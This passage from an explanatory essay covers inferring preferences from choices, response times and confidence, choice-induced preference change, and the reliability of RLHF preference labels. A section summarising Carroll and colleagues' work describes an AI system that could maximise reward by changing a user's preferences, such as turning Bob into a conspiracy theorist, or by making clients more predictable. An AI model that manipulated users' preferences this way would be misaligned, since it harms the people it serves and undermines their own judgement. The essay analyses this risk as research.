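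F_quiet(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_bright(t) for every t.

In other words, Anna must have picked the bright flat at least as often as the quiet one by any deadline the analyst sets. If she has, the bright flat leads by more than any given amount at least as often as the quiet one does, because quick picks come from large differences. Her average difference therefore can't favour the quiet flat. In the example, her fastest picks are all for the quiet flat, so the condition fails and the analyst rightly draws no conclusion from her 60%.

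The analyst only needs to know that response time falls as the difference grows, not how quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that data from the usual models (logit, probit and standard diffusion) always meet the condition, so nothing is lost if one of these models is true.

With symmetric noise, response times can reveal preferences between flats that Anna has never compared. If she picks a third flat slowly over the bright one but quickly over the quiet one, the bright flat must be closer to it in value, and so better than the quiet one. Average times could give the wrong answer, so for each comparison the analyst takes the times when she picked the third flat and uses their (1 − p)/p percentile, where p is how often she picked it. This is the 25th percentile if she picks it 80% of the time, and the 67th if she picks it 60% of the time.

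None of this overturns the proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate values from mistakes. Someone who always picked the worse of two flats, and chose faster the worse it was, would produce the same response times as a sensible chooser.

### What algorithms gain from response times

The ratio v/a has led to several methods for learning preferences faster. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* considers an online shop where people skip nearly every product. The choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. A program that used only choices could look for products people find hard to decide on, but these can't be identified in advance, and people take longest over them. The paper fitted the diffusion model to the participants in three real data sets and simulated further choices from it. For the same total time, programs that also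 used response times identified the best option more reliably than programs that used choices alone. When preferences were weak, response times added little but did not make the results worse.

The ratio needs an average time for each question, but large data sets often contain only one answer per question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore predict the average time from the options, and design the training so that small errors in this prediction have almost no effect on the learned values. They prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and much more slowly when response times are included. In the simplest case, one repeated comparison with a = 1, their formulas imply that choices alone need about 7 times as many answers for the same precision when the drift is 2, and about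 34 times as many when it is 3. Their experiments also showed large gains, including on a set of roughly 500,000 images, but they simulated all the response times with the diffusion model.

The results with real response times are less impressive. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times, not a diffusion model. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in value. Because it compares annotators only with themselves, it doesn't matter that some are slow readers. With simulated times, it matched a choice-only method while using 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref, a collection of judgements of language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers, the response times did not help. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their judgements, so the recorded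 times covered much more than the choice.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging test, on the problem that pooled choices can hide how strongly people feel. If 70% of people prefer one answer by 0.5 and 30% prefer the other by 2, people are better off on average with the second answer, but at a = 1 the first wins 52% of the choices. Their method gives quick choices more weight and recovers the average preference even if each person answers only once and stays anonymous.

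A method that combines choices with response times was tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The aim was to estimate the direction of the group's average preference, meaning how it trades money against delay. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the score levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone and rose to 0.998 with response times added. This reduced the angle between the estimate and the target from roughly 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The improvement is modest, and the target itself came from fitting a choice model to each participant. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

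*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related theoretical result about models that infer a new person's rewards from a few examples in the prompt. Preference labels alone are not enough for this in general, but under the diffusion model, adding response times to the examples makes it possible.

### What confidence adds

The agent could also ask Anna how sure she is about each choice. Morris and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's confidence tracked the quality of their choices quite well. Her answers would help the agent separate considered choices from momentary noise.

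Suppose her choices follow her values with a beta of 3 when she says she is sure, and 0.5 when she says she isn't. He thinks one of two flats is better for her by 1 but has no idea which. If she picks the bright flat and says she is sure, he should be 95% confident that it is the better one, but only 62% confident if she says she isn't. Six unsure picks of the same flat would move him as far as one sure pick.

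He would have to learn these two betas from her repeated choices, since one client's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". The gain may also be small in practice. The MultiPref workers had marked each preference as clear or slight, and Kaufmann and colleagues tried using these labels in place of response times. The reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement between the four workers who judged each pair worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points. One worker's tiredness or misreading doesn't affect the other three, so their errors are at least partly independent. If all four share a prejudice, however, their agreement will make the prejudice look like a strong preference.

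Confidence and speed also overlap. If both depend on how quickly the evidence builds up in Anna's mind, the agent shouldn't treat the speed of a choice and her confidence in it as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Why a persistent error stays hidden

In the diffusion model, the drift depends on what Anna believes the flats are worth to her. If the bright flat is worth v more and she overestimates the difference by e, the drift is v + e. Her times then follow from this sum, just as her choices do. At a = 1:

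| True advantage of the bright flat | Her error | Drift | Picks of the bright flat | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The first two rows are identical, so the agent could not learn from any number of timed choices whether Anna is right. In the third row, a larger mistake makes her faster, more consistent and presumably more confident. An agent that treated speed as a sign of self-knowledge would therefore trust her most when her mistake was largest. In the last row, she hesitates only because her error cancels the real difference between the flats. She would hesitate just as long if the flats were equally good and she judged them correctly.

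Confidence could help if the agent asked about something other than the choice. Anna may be certain that she prefers the bright flat today but much less certain that she will feel the same after a winter there. If people who have never lived on a main road know that they are guessing, the agent could use their doubts to decide whose choices to discount. But someone who believes that she can sleep through anything would report no doubts, even if she was wrong.

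To reduce the shared error, he needs a measurement that doesn't depend on Anna's idea of herself, such as how often she wakes during a trial week in the bright flat. A noisy party or a mild week could distort this record, but neither is related to why she liked the listing. He would still have to judge how much a broken night matters to her. If he could do that without relying on her self-image, and the result was only as precise as her choices, averaging the two would remove half of the error variance. Using an equally precise answer to another question instead would remove a tenth if its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with those in her choices.

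## When choosing or answering changes the preference

So far the letting agent has combined Anna's choices, answers and response times as if her preference stayed the same while he collected them. But if picking the bright flat makes her like it more, her second pick partly reflects the effect of the first.

Suppose the bright and quiet flats are worth the same to her. Each time she picks one, its value to her rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5. At beta = 1, her first pick is a coin toss. If she picks the bright flat, it is now worth 1 more than the quiet one, so she picks it again with probability 73%. If she keeps picking it, the probability rises to 88% and then to 95%. The probability that she picks the same flat four times in a row is 61%, compared with 12.5% if the values had stayed equal. An agent that assumes fixed values would take four matching picks as good evidence of a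 preference she had all along. The first pick was momentary noise, but repetition doesn't average it out, because that pick changes the values behind every later one.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment on whether choosing changes preferences, the free-choice paradigm, in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, at having rejected something with good points or accepted something with bad ones, and they reduce it by changing how much they like the two items.

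Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the ratings would spread even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice can reflect a difference that the first ratings missed. Suppose Anna rates both flats 7 today, but over many days her ratings would average 7.5 for the bright one and 6.5 for the quiet one. At beta = 1, she chooses the bright flat 73% of the time. When she rates the flats again, her ratings will average 7.5 and 6.5, whichever she chose. If she chose the bright flat, the ratings have moved 1 point in favour of her choice, and if she chose the quiet one, they have moved 1 point against it. On average, they move 0.73 − 0.27, or almost half a point, in favour of the flat she chose.

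The argument holds as long as ratings are imperfect and both ratings and choices partly follow preferences. Adding a control group who rated twice without choosing didn't solve the problem, because researchers usually dropped the roughly one-quarter of choosers who went against their first ratings. They kept everyone in the control group, including people who would also have chosen against their ratings.

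Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though a more limited version holds. The practical concern remains that ratings can spread without any change in preference. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments in which people's preferences never changed. Ratings still spread after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones, a contrast psychologists had long treated as a sign of dissonance.

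### How much change is left?

One remedy is to have some people rate the items twice before they choose. Choosing can't have caused any spread between their two ratings, so researchers can subtract that spread from the spread in people who rate, choose, and then rate again. Chen and Risen found that ratings did spread even when people chose last. In their first experiment, choosing between the two ratings added no detectable spread. In their second, which made the choice more important, it added a little, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

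Izuma and Murayama pooled four estimates from studies that dealt with the problem and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (d = 0.26). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had put the effect at 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. They found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias explained the effect.

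Some experiments have not found this effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports one that specifically asked people to compare the items and found no evidence of change. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered experiment that effectively randomised which option people picked and paid them according to their decisions. It found no support for the effect in choices between lotteries. Perhaps choosing has less influence when the options are sums of money with known odds than when people have to judge how much they like something. On balance, the effect seems real but modest, and it probably matters most when Anna is nearly indifferent.

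### Choices people never made

Researchers can also remove the problem by using a choice that contains no information about the person. Izuma and Murayama describe a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations shown for 2 milliseconds, when the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. Afterward, people liked the destinations they thought they had picked more than they had before, but their liking didn't change when a computer had made the choice. The effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, so it is weak evidence by itself.

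The photograph trick, in which people defend a choice they didn't make, can also have lasting effects. In a later study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues switched some of people's choices, then showed them the same pairs of faces again. People became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found something similar with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They secretly reversed some of the participants' survey answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals, and a week later their attitudes were still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants the researchers had asked to argue for those positions.

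A letting site could do this to Anna by accident. If it treats a stray click as a preference and tells her it is showing her bright flats "because you prefer them", she may come to prefer them. Asking her to explain why she prefers them could strengthen the effect.

### The jam study

Explaining a real preference can change it as well. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters (average correlation 0.11) than students who just rated the jams (0.55). In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

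Wilson and Schooler argue that people give the reasons that come to mind and are easy to put into words, and then adjust their liking to fit. For example, someone may say a jam is lumpy because that is easy to describe, and then like it less, even though the lumps hadn't bothered her before.

Experts are an odd standard for judging students' preferences, since a student who disagrees with them about jam isn't necessarily wrong about what she likes. The jam study also had a small sample, and the best-known follow-up changed the task instead of repeating it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had given reasons tended to pick different posters from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. This is better evidence of harm because it judges the choices by the students' own later opinions.

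Wilson and colleagues expected giving reasons to change people's attitudes mainly when they know little about the thing, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a reason against their first feeling happens to be on their mind. They did not conclude that giving reasons always makes attitudes worse. Anna knows little about living on a main road. If the agent asks her to justify her choice, she may talk about rent and floor area, which are easy to describe, and care more about them afterwards.

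### Snacks that gain and lose value

In the snack experiment that Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed, people rated each snack only once, so the researchers inferred changes in value from the choices. They assumed that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The amount that best explained the choices averaged $0.18, on a scale that ran up to $3. Each snack appeared seven times, so one that a person rejected every time would lose $1.26 in total. When the researchers let the gain and the loss differ, chosen snacks usually gained more than rejected ones lost.

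To check that the method didn't detect change where there was none, the researchers ran it on simulated people with fixed values, and the best-fitting shift was close to zero. The updated values also predicted how long real people took to choose better than their stated prices did, although the researchers hadn't used those times to calculate the values. Some pairs with similar stated prices turned out to be easy choices.

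This doesn't prove that picking a snack causes someone to like it more. Zylberberg and colleagues built a second model in which a person's thoughts about a snack carry over from one choice to the next. This model produced much the same pattern without any adjustment after the choice, so they suspect the change happens while people are deciding. They also discuss a proposal by Douglas Lee and Giovanni Pezzulo that people rate an item on its most obvious features and consider more features when a choice is hard. If so, the second rating may be better informed than the first.

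Treating every inconsistency as noise is risky. A model with fixed values has to count every choice that goes against someone's stated prices as an error. This makes people's choices look careless, when some of them may have chosen exactly what they wanted at that moment.

The inferred values can be wrong too. Suppose Anna values the bright flat 2 more than the quiet one in the mornings, when she notices the sun, and values them equally in the evenings. At beta = 1, she picks the bright flat 88% of the time in the mornings and 50% in the evenings. If the agent sees equal numbers of morning and evening choices, he sees her pick it 69% of the time and infers a constant difference of 0.8. That is too low for the mornings, too high for the evenings, and lower than the average difference of 1.

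### Working out one's own desires

If people do change their preferences to fit their behaviour, they may benefit from it, as Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational*. In his account, a person acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. This is roughly inverse reinforcement learning applied to one's own behaviour.

Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. Habit, instinct or social norms may have produced the action without any such reasoning, but those influences can contain information that conscious reasoning lacks. Suppose Anna has walked home along a quiet side street for years without thinking about it. If she notices this and concludes that she values quiet, she can use that conclusion when she chooses a flat. If the habit formed because the main road wore her out, she has learned something true about herself.

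But perhaps she started using the side street when roadworks closed the main road, and never switched back. The same inference then gives her a desire unrelated to how she feels about noise. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects more generally that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right. Whether rationalisation helps depends on the domain, and in many important domains it probably doesn't.

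This objection seems right for Anna's lease. A habit is informative if experience has shaped it, and she has too little experience of main roads for her habits to reflect how they affect her. She may have signed largely because the sun came out during the viewing. If she infers from signing that she loves light and can put up with traffic, she misreads her choice as an observer might, and will base later choices on that mistake. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) warns of the same danger, that rationalisation puts errors into the picture of the world that people need for planning.

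The cognitive scientist Barbara Sarnecka suggests instead that rationalisation helps mainly by making people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. It could do this even if the desires they adopted were poor guides to what would make them happy.

### When the observer gains from the change

A system that keeps asking Anna questions and learning from her answers can also become more accurate because her preferences change. If the bright flat is worth 1 more to her and beta is 1, even a system with both numbers exactly right can predict her pick correctly only 73% of the time. With the shifts from the opening example, two picks of the bright flat raise the difference to 3, and the system is then right 95% of the time. If its designers reward it for accurate predictions, training could favour questions that make her more predictable, even though nobody intended it.

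The closest formal work on this problem concerns AI systems that change people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual reinforcement learning model so that a person's reward function depends on her current state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. The designer must decide which version of the person should judge each action.

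In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first step scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist who likes such material, so each further step scores 100. If the system scores every step by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him, although the original Bob would never want it.

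Using only Bob's initial preferences is risky too, because if he already believes in conspiracies when the system first measures them, its best policy is to keep him that way. It would even pull him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues note that measuring his preferences again from time to time may not help, because by then he may sincerely say that he wants to stay as he is. The agent has the same problem with Anna's four matching picks, since a new measurement can confirm a preference that the earlier ones produced.

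Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably fix this. It would stop a two-step planner from gaining by converting Bob, but it can encourage clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and erodes the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person the system could produce would judge it at least as good as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

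### Finding out whether the questions did it

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for Anna, but an agent with many clients can estimate the difference.

He could randomise the order of his questions. If half his clients choose between flats before they say how much light matters and the other half choose afterwards, a difference between the groups' answers suggests that choosing affected what they said. The comparison doesn't show which clients changed, and effects in opposite directions may cancel out. Randomising prevents a fixed order from biasing everyone's answers the same way, but it doesn't remove the effect on any individual client.

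He needs some flats that clients rate twice but never choose between, to separate the effect of choosing from the effects of mood and time. If the ratings of these flats also rise, his clients may be in a better mood. But these flats don't solve Chen and Risen's problem, so he also needs some pairs that clients choose between only after rating them twice. Suppose the gap between the chosen and rejected flats' ratings grows by 0.8 points when clients choose between the two ratings, and by 0.5 when they choose after both. Choosing then accounts for about 0.3 points. Even this comparison would miss a general change in how much clients care about light, because that would affect every bright flat, including those they never chose between.

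A delayed retest can show whether a change fades, but studies disagree about how long to wait. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one experiment in which changes in people's book ratings held steady for 30 minutes, and another in which changes in their job ratings had disappeared after 90 minutes. Sharot and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations again after three years. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people still rated the chosen destinations more highly, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result. The same people made the study's comparison choices three years later, after their final ratings, and those choices may have been more or less noisy than the original ones. The study also didn't report a significant difference between the two conditions at the retest.

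If Anna gives a different answer after a month, either her first answer was temporary or something has happened since. If she gives the same answer, she may have had the preference before the agent asked, the question may have changed her preference for good, or she may just remember what she said.

He could learn more by leaving a random group of clients almost entirely alone until they choose a flat, then asking all his clients a year later how they like their flats. If the clients he questioned were easier to predict but are no happier with their flats, his better predictions don't mean he understood them better.

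## Preference labels used to train language models

Suppose Anna takes a part-time job comparing chatbot answers. Developers use judgements like hers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. The developers face the same problem as the letting agent on a larger scale, because they collect quick choices from many strangers and rarely ask anyone the same question twice.

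### From one click to a trained model

One of Anna's prompts is a question about how to sleep next to a busy road. Answer A is a short list that starts with earplugs, and answer B is a longer explanation of how noise disturbs sleep. She reads both and clicks A, and that click is a preference label.

The developer uses many such labels to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the difference between the two scores determines P(A), the predicted probability that Anna picks A. When Anna picks A, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P(A). The push on the score difference is proportional to 1 − P(A). If A already scores 3 points higher, P(A) is 95% and her click has little effect. If A scores 3 points lower, P(A) is 5% and the push is about twenty times as strong. An accidental click on the obviously worse answer can therefore influence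 the reward model more than a considered choice that it already predicted.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If annotators like Anna tend to click on short lists, the model will write more of them, including in reply to questions that no annotator saw.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this process assumes that Anna has a preference between the two answers, that her click captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Researchers have argued for years about how to combine labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues think the first question should be whether the labels are preferences at all. The Bradley-Terry rule assumes they are, because it treats each click as a noisy reading of the difference between two fixed scores.

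### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the card trick from the choice blindness experiments to preference labeling. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked why it was better. On four of these pages, each participant saw the rejected answer instead.

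People objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices reflected no preference, because the swap came after the choice. Anna could have a clear preference when she clicks and forget the details before the next page loads. In ordinary annotation, nobody replaces the label afterwards. Wu's page also made the swap hard to notice, since it showed only one answer and no letter to identify it.

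The reasons people gave help to separate these possibilities. On 34.5% of the swapped trials, people didn't object but gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen. Their reasons matched the swapped answer on 21% of trials and were too vague to match either on 35.5%. So a good many people who missed the swap still remembered something about their choice, while only about a fifth of the trials show someone clearly defending the substitute. (Language models did the initial coding of these reasons.)

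People who defended the substitute may still have had a preference when they chose a minute earlier. The experiment tests whether people can keep track of their choices. To find out whether a choice reflected a preference, a developer has to show the same people the same pair again.

### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer used stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later to judge some of the same pairs again, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

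A repeat rate of 68% is hard to interpret because it could arise in at least two ways. People may have a real but noisy preference on every pair, since someone who picks her favoured answer 80% of the time, with fresh noise each time, repeats herself 68% of the time. Or they may have completely firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. A third session wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that people will give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. The predictions differ in a fourth session, when people would give the same answer all four times in 41% of cases under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

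Both calculations leave out the option "about the same". Choosing it the second time counted as a change, so a person who answered at random would have repeated her first answer less than half the time.

Annotators can answer other questions consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. People seem less consistent when judging which answer is better, and different people agree even less often. Wu's participants chose the answer that HH-RLHF records as preferred only 56% of the time.

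### How many labels can be wrong?

To see how much bad labels matter, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on about 160,000 HH-RLHF comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average difference in score between the preferred answer and the other answer in a test pair. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 33% halved it for Gemma.

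Developers usually check pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. A developer who checks only this measure could easily miss the damage, because it changed much less in the main accuracy tests. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%.

Part of this gap is harmless. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.9. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, A still wins 81% of the time, and the difference falls to 1.4. With enough data, randomly reversing fewer than half the labels shrinks every score difference without changing which answer scores higher, so steady accuracy is partly a good sign.

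With real, limited data, reversing labels does change the order. When 10% of labels were reversed, DeBERTa ordered 11% of test pairs differently than it did when trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely fell because the model newly got nearly as many pairs right as it newly got wrong.

Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that answer. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own top scores still rose with the number of answers, but this would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 tends to be higher than the highest of 4. Wu didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

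Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both models. For DeBERTa, 40% of test pairs changed order, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clear cases. This is worrying because annotators are presumably least consistent on close calls.

However, Wu reversed *every* label among the close calls. If Anna had no preference on those pairs and chose at random, she would reverse only about half. Random choices would make it harder for the reward model to learn fine distinctions from close calls, whereas reversing every label trains it to learn the opposite distinctions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a consistent bias on close calls than about the effect of indifference.

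### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories to distinguish the reasons a label can fail to reflect a preference. They take the idea of a *non-attitude* from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their earlier answers to the same questions. He suspected that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

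| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example: one person's ratings of the same reply | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing, but the task requires an answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever seems important at that moment | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
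| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The examples come from PRISM, a data set in which people chat with language models and score the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In both, they looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median inconsistency rate per annotator was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

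These rates include more than changes of mind. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one reply was better. The rate was 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't clearly explain why it is so much higher.

The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two innocent questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The differences on the reactor pair look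 like a real effect of wording, or at least of how well people understood the technical terms.

### Forty-four repeated ratings

The clearest cases of inconsistency are 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM where someone twice scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled.

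The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to repeated annotations selected because their scores disagreed, so it can't show how often people rate things they have no opinion about.

Ghafouri and colleagues also did the classification themselves, and it partly assumes its result. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference that an annotator might have about the content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in that category. But an annotator might find "Hi there!" too chirpy for a bank's chatbot and fine elsewhere, or might score it by comparing it with the last reply they read. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that they can't observe what annotators were thinking.

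Inattention could also explain many of these ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. This doesn't rule out inattention, since someone can pass a check and then stop paying attention when the next item is a greeting. A rushed rating looks the same in the data as one given without an opinion. Neither is much use for training the reward model, but they call for different responses, because better pay might make Anna read more carefully without giving her an opinion on "Hi there!".

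### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The most striking figure in the paper is that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To judge it, one has to know what Ghafouri and colleagues mean by inconsistent here, because they didn't use repeated items. They sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

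inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance of her ratings in random sets of prompts.

A high ratio can be a sign of careful reading. Suppose five privacy prompts range from an innocent question to a request for a stranger's medical records. Anna gets a higher ratio if she rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 than if she rates all five 90 and leaves her other ratings unchanged, but the spread-out ratings may well be better.

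The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. A ceiling effect may explain some of the gap, since ratings close to 100 have little room to vary. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, although they describe it as the shift that filtering produces. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

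For the majority judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The verdicts depend on who is in a small sample, which is a problem for developers, but the result can't show that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

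### When averaging is enough

A developer who needs only the average preference could still use labels that are individually unreliable. Suppose 60% of annotators have a real preference and choose answer A 80% of the time, while the other 40% choose between two answers at random. A then wins 68% of the labels. The random choices reduce A's lead, so the developer needs more labels, but he still picks the right answer.

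Group averages can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects judgements about advertisements placed in chatbot answers, repeatedly splits those judgements into random halves and estimates people's preferences from each. The reliability across halves was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled as such and 0.966 when they weren't.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat an answer's value on each occasion as its average value plus a disturbance. They prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the disturbances are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Momentary noise can meet this condition.

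The condition fails when people without a preference follow a habit. Suppose A is the shorter answer, and the 40% of annotators without a preference pick the longer answer 90% of the time instead of choosing at random. If 70% of the other annotators prefer A, it gets 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% of the labels and loses. Collecting more labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong winner. Reliability across halves would also be high, because both halves contain people with the same habit.

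He could reply that a richer noise model can include such habits, with terms for the length of an answer or the reliability of each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but say they don't distinguish a label with no information from one that depends on the wording. That seems too pessimistic, because a model can have a separate class for people who answer at random, though it is difficult to find data to fit it. If a website shows the two answers in random order, the developer can measure any habit of picking the first one and correct for it. He can't do the same for length, because some people really do prefer longer answers, and he can't tell from the labels alone whether Anna chose one out of taste or habit. To decide, he needs a normative assumption, as the letting agent did.

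### Context that the labels leave out

Labels can mislead even when every annotator knows what she wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day or her instructions.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of them lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average. But each label records only which answer someone prefers, not by how much, so 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

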